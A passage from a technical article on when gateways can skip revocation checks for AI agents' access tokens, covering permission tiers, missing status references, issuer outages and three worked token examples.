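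In Singla's draft, a token's permissions determine its tier, and operators may not choose the tier for speed or availability alone. A shared catalog assigns each permission to a tier and sets its maximum token lifetime. If a permission has no active entry, the verifier must reject the token. Published versions of the catalog can't change, so an issuer and a verifier that use the same version should assign the same tier.

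None of Singla's tiers allows the verifier to skip the check, even for five-minute tokens. This is stricter than Housley's rule, but it makes sense where agents can renew their own tokens. A shared catalog can classify an operation such as reading a file, but it can't account for how confidential a particular company's files are.

The safest arrangement is for the gateway to skip the check only when the permission, the issuer and the gateway's own policy all allow it. The permission sets the minimum check, the issuer marks tokens for which it provides no revocation information, and the gateway's policy may be stricter than either. If the issuer marks a token for a $500 order but the gateway's policy requires a status check for orders, the gateway has no status to check. It should refuse the order and ask for a token whose status it can check. The agent should have no part in deciding whether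 to skip the check, because an attacker may be controlling it.

### Missing references and outages

A token with no reference to a revocation list or introspection endpoint may still be revocable. The issuer may never revoke such tokens, but it may also have forgotten the reference, used a format with no field for it, or expected the gateway to know the address already. HARICA's newer website certificates, for example, have no OCSP address by default, but HARICA can still revoke them through its revocation lists.

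Housley's standard avoids this ambiguity by requiring an explicit mark. If a certificate has neither the new mark nor the older one for OCSP servers, the verifier must determine its revocation status, even if the certificate doesn't say where to look. Gateways should treat agent tokens the same way. If a token has no mark and the gateway knows of no source for its status, the status is unknown and the gateway should refuse the call.

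The rule matters in designs such as Asor's, where the status reference is optional. If a software fault makes the company's server omit the reference, the gateway accepts those tokens until they expire, and its logs may not show that a check is missing. If tokens without a reference had to carry a mark, the gateway would refuse the first token that had neither, which would expose the fault at once.

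An outage of the issuer's server doesn't justify skipping a required revocation check, because whether a token needs one depends on its permissions, lifetime and limits, which the outage doesn't change. If the company decided in advance that a 60-second search token needs no check, the gateway can still accept it while the server is down. An order that needed a check before the server failed still needs one during the outage.

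The gateway should record "no check required" and "check failed" as separate results. The first means that the company accepted the risk beforehand, and the second means that the gateway couldn't get information it needed. If the software records both as "not revoked", an investigator can't later tell which calls went through without a required check.

### Three tokens

The conditions give different answers for three tokens. The first lets an agent search a public catalogue for 60 seconds, in at most 150 calls. The second is the purchasing agent's 15-minute token. The third lets a coding agent deploy software to the company's production servers for eight hours and pass parts of the work to agents that handle building and testing.

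| Condition | 60-second public search | 15-minute purchase | 8-hour deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short lifetime | Yes, if detection is slow | No | No |
| Low cap on calls or value | Yes | No, there is no total limit | No |
| Read-only or reversible | Yes, if the search terms are harmless | No | No |
| Key-bound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One audience | Yes | Yes | No, it covers several services |
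| No further delegation | Yes | No | No |
| Renewal that the issuer can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most calls in the full lifetime, at two a second | 120 | 1,800 | 57,600 |
| Suitable check | None | A live query for each order | A live check with each deployment |

The gateway can skip the check for the search token if the issuer has marked the token as exempt. If the company detects compromise within a second, the token's lifetime alone doesn't justify skipping the check. The low harm does, because a revoked agent could make at most 150 searches for public information, however fast it worked. Skipping may save little work, though, if the gateway already keeps a revocation list for other tokens. It can then look this one up in memory, and might as well do so. Skipping is most useful for an outside catalogue that has no list and no connection to the issuer.

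The purchase token needs a revocation check. If the company revokes it with 840 seconds left and the agent places a $500 order with every call, the loss could reach $840,000. The company could split the token into a search token and a series of 30-second tokens, each valid for one order. That would cut the possible loss after revocation to $500, provided the agent held only one order token at a time. But the agent would have to contact the authorization server before every order, so omitting the gateway's own query would save little.

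For the deployment token, the number of calls is a poor measure of risk. One hostile release could copy customer data or create new credentials that still work after the company revokes the agent's grant. Neither a one-call budget nor a 60-second lifetime would prevent this. The service that publishes the software should check the grant in the same atomic operation that makes the release live.

The company can still approve a full day's work at once by keeping the eight-hour grant as a record at the authorization server. For each deployment, the server then issues a short-lived token that the agent can't delegate. If the company revokes the grant at noon, the server stops issuing tokens, and the publishing service refuses a token the agent obtained at 11:59 but hasn't yet used.
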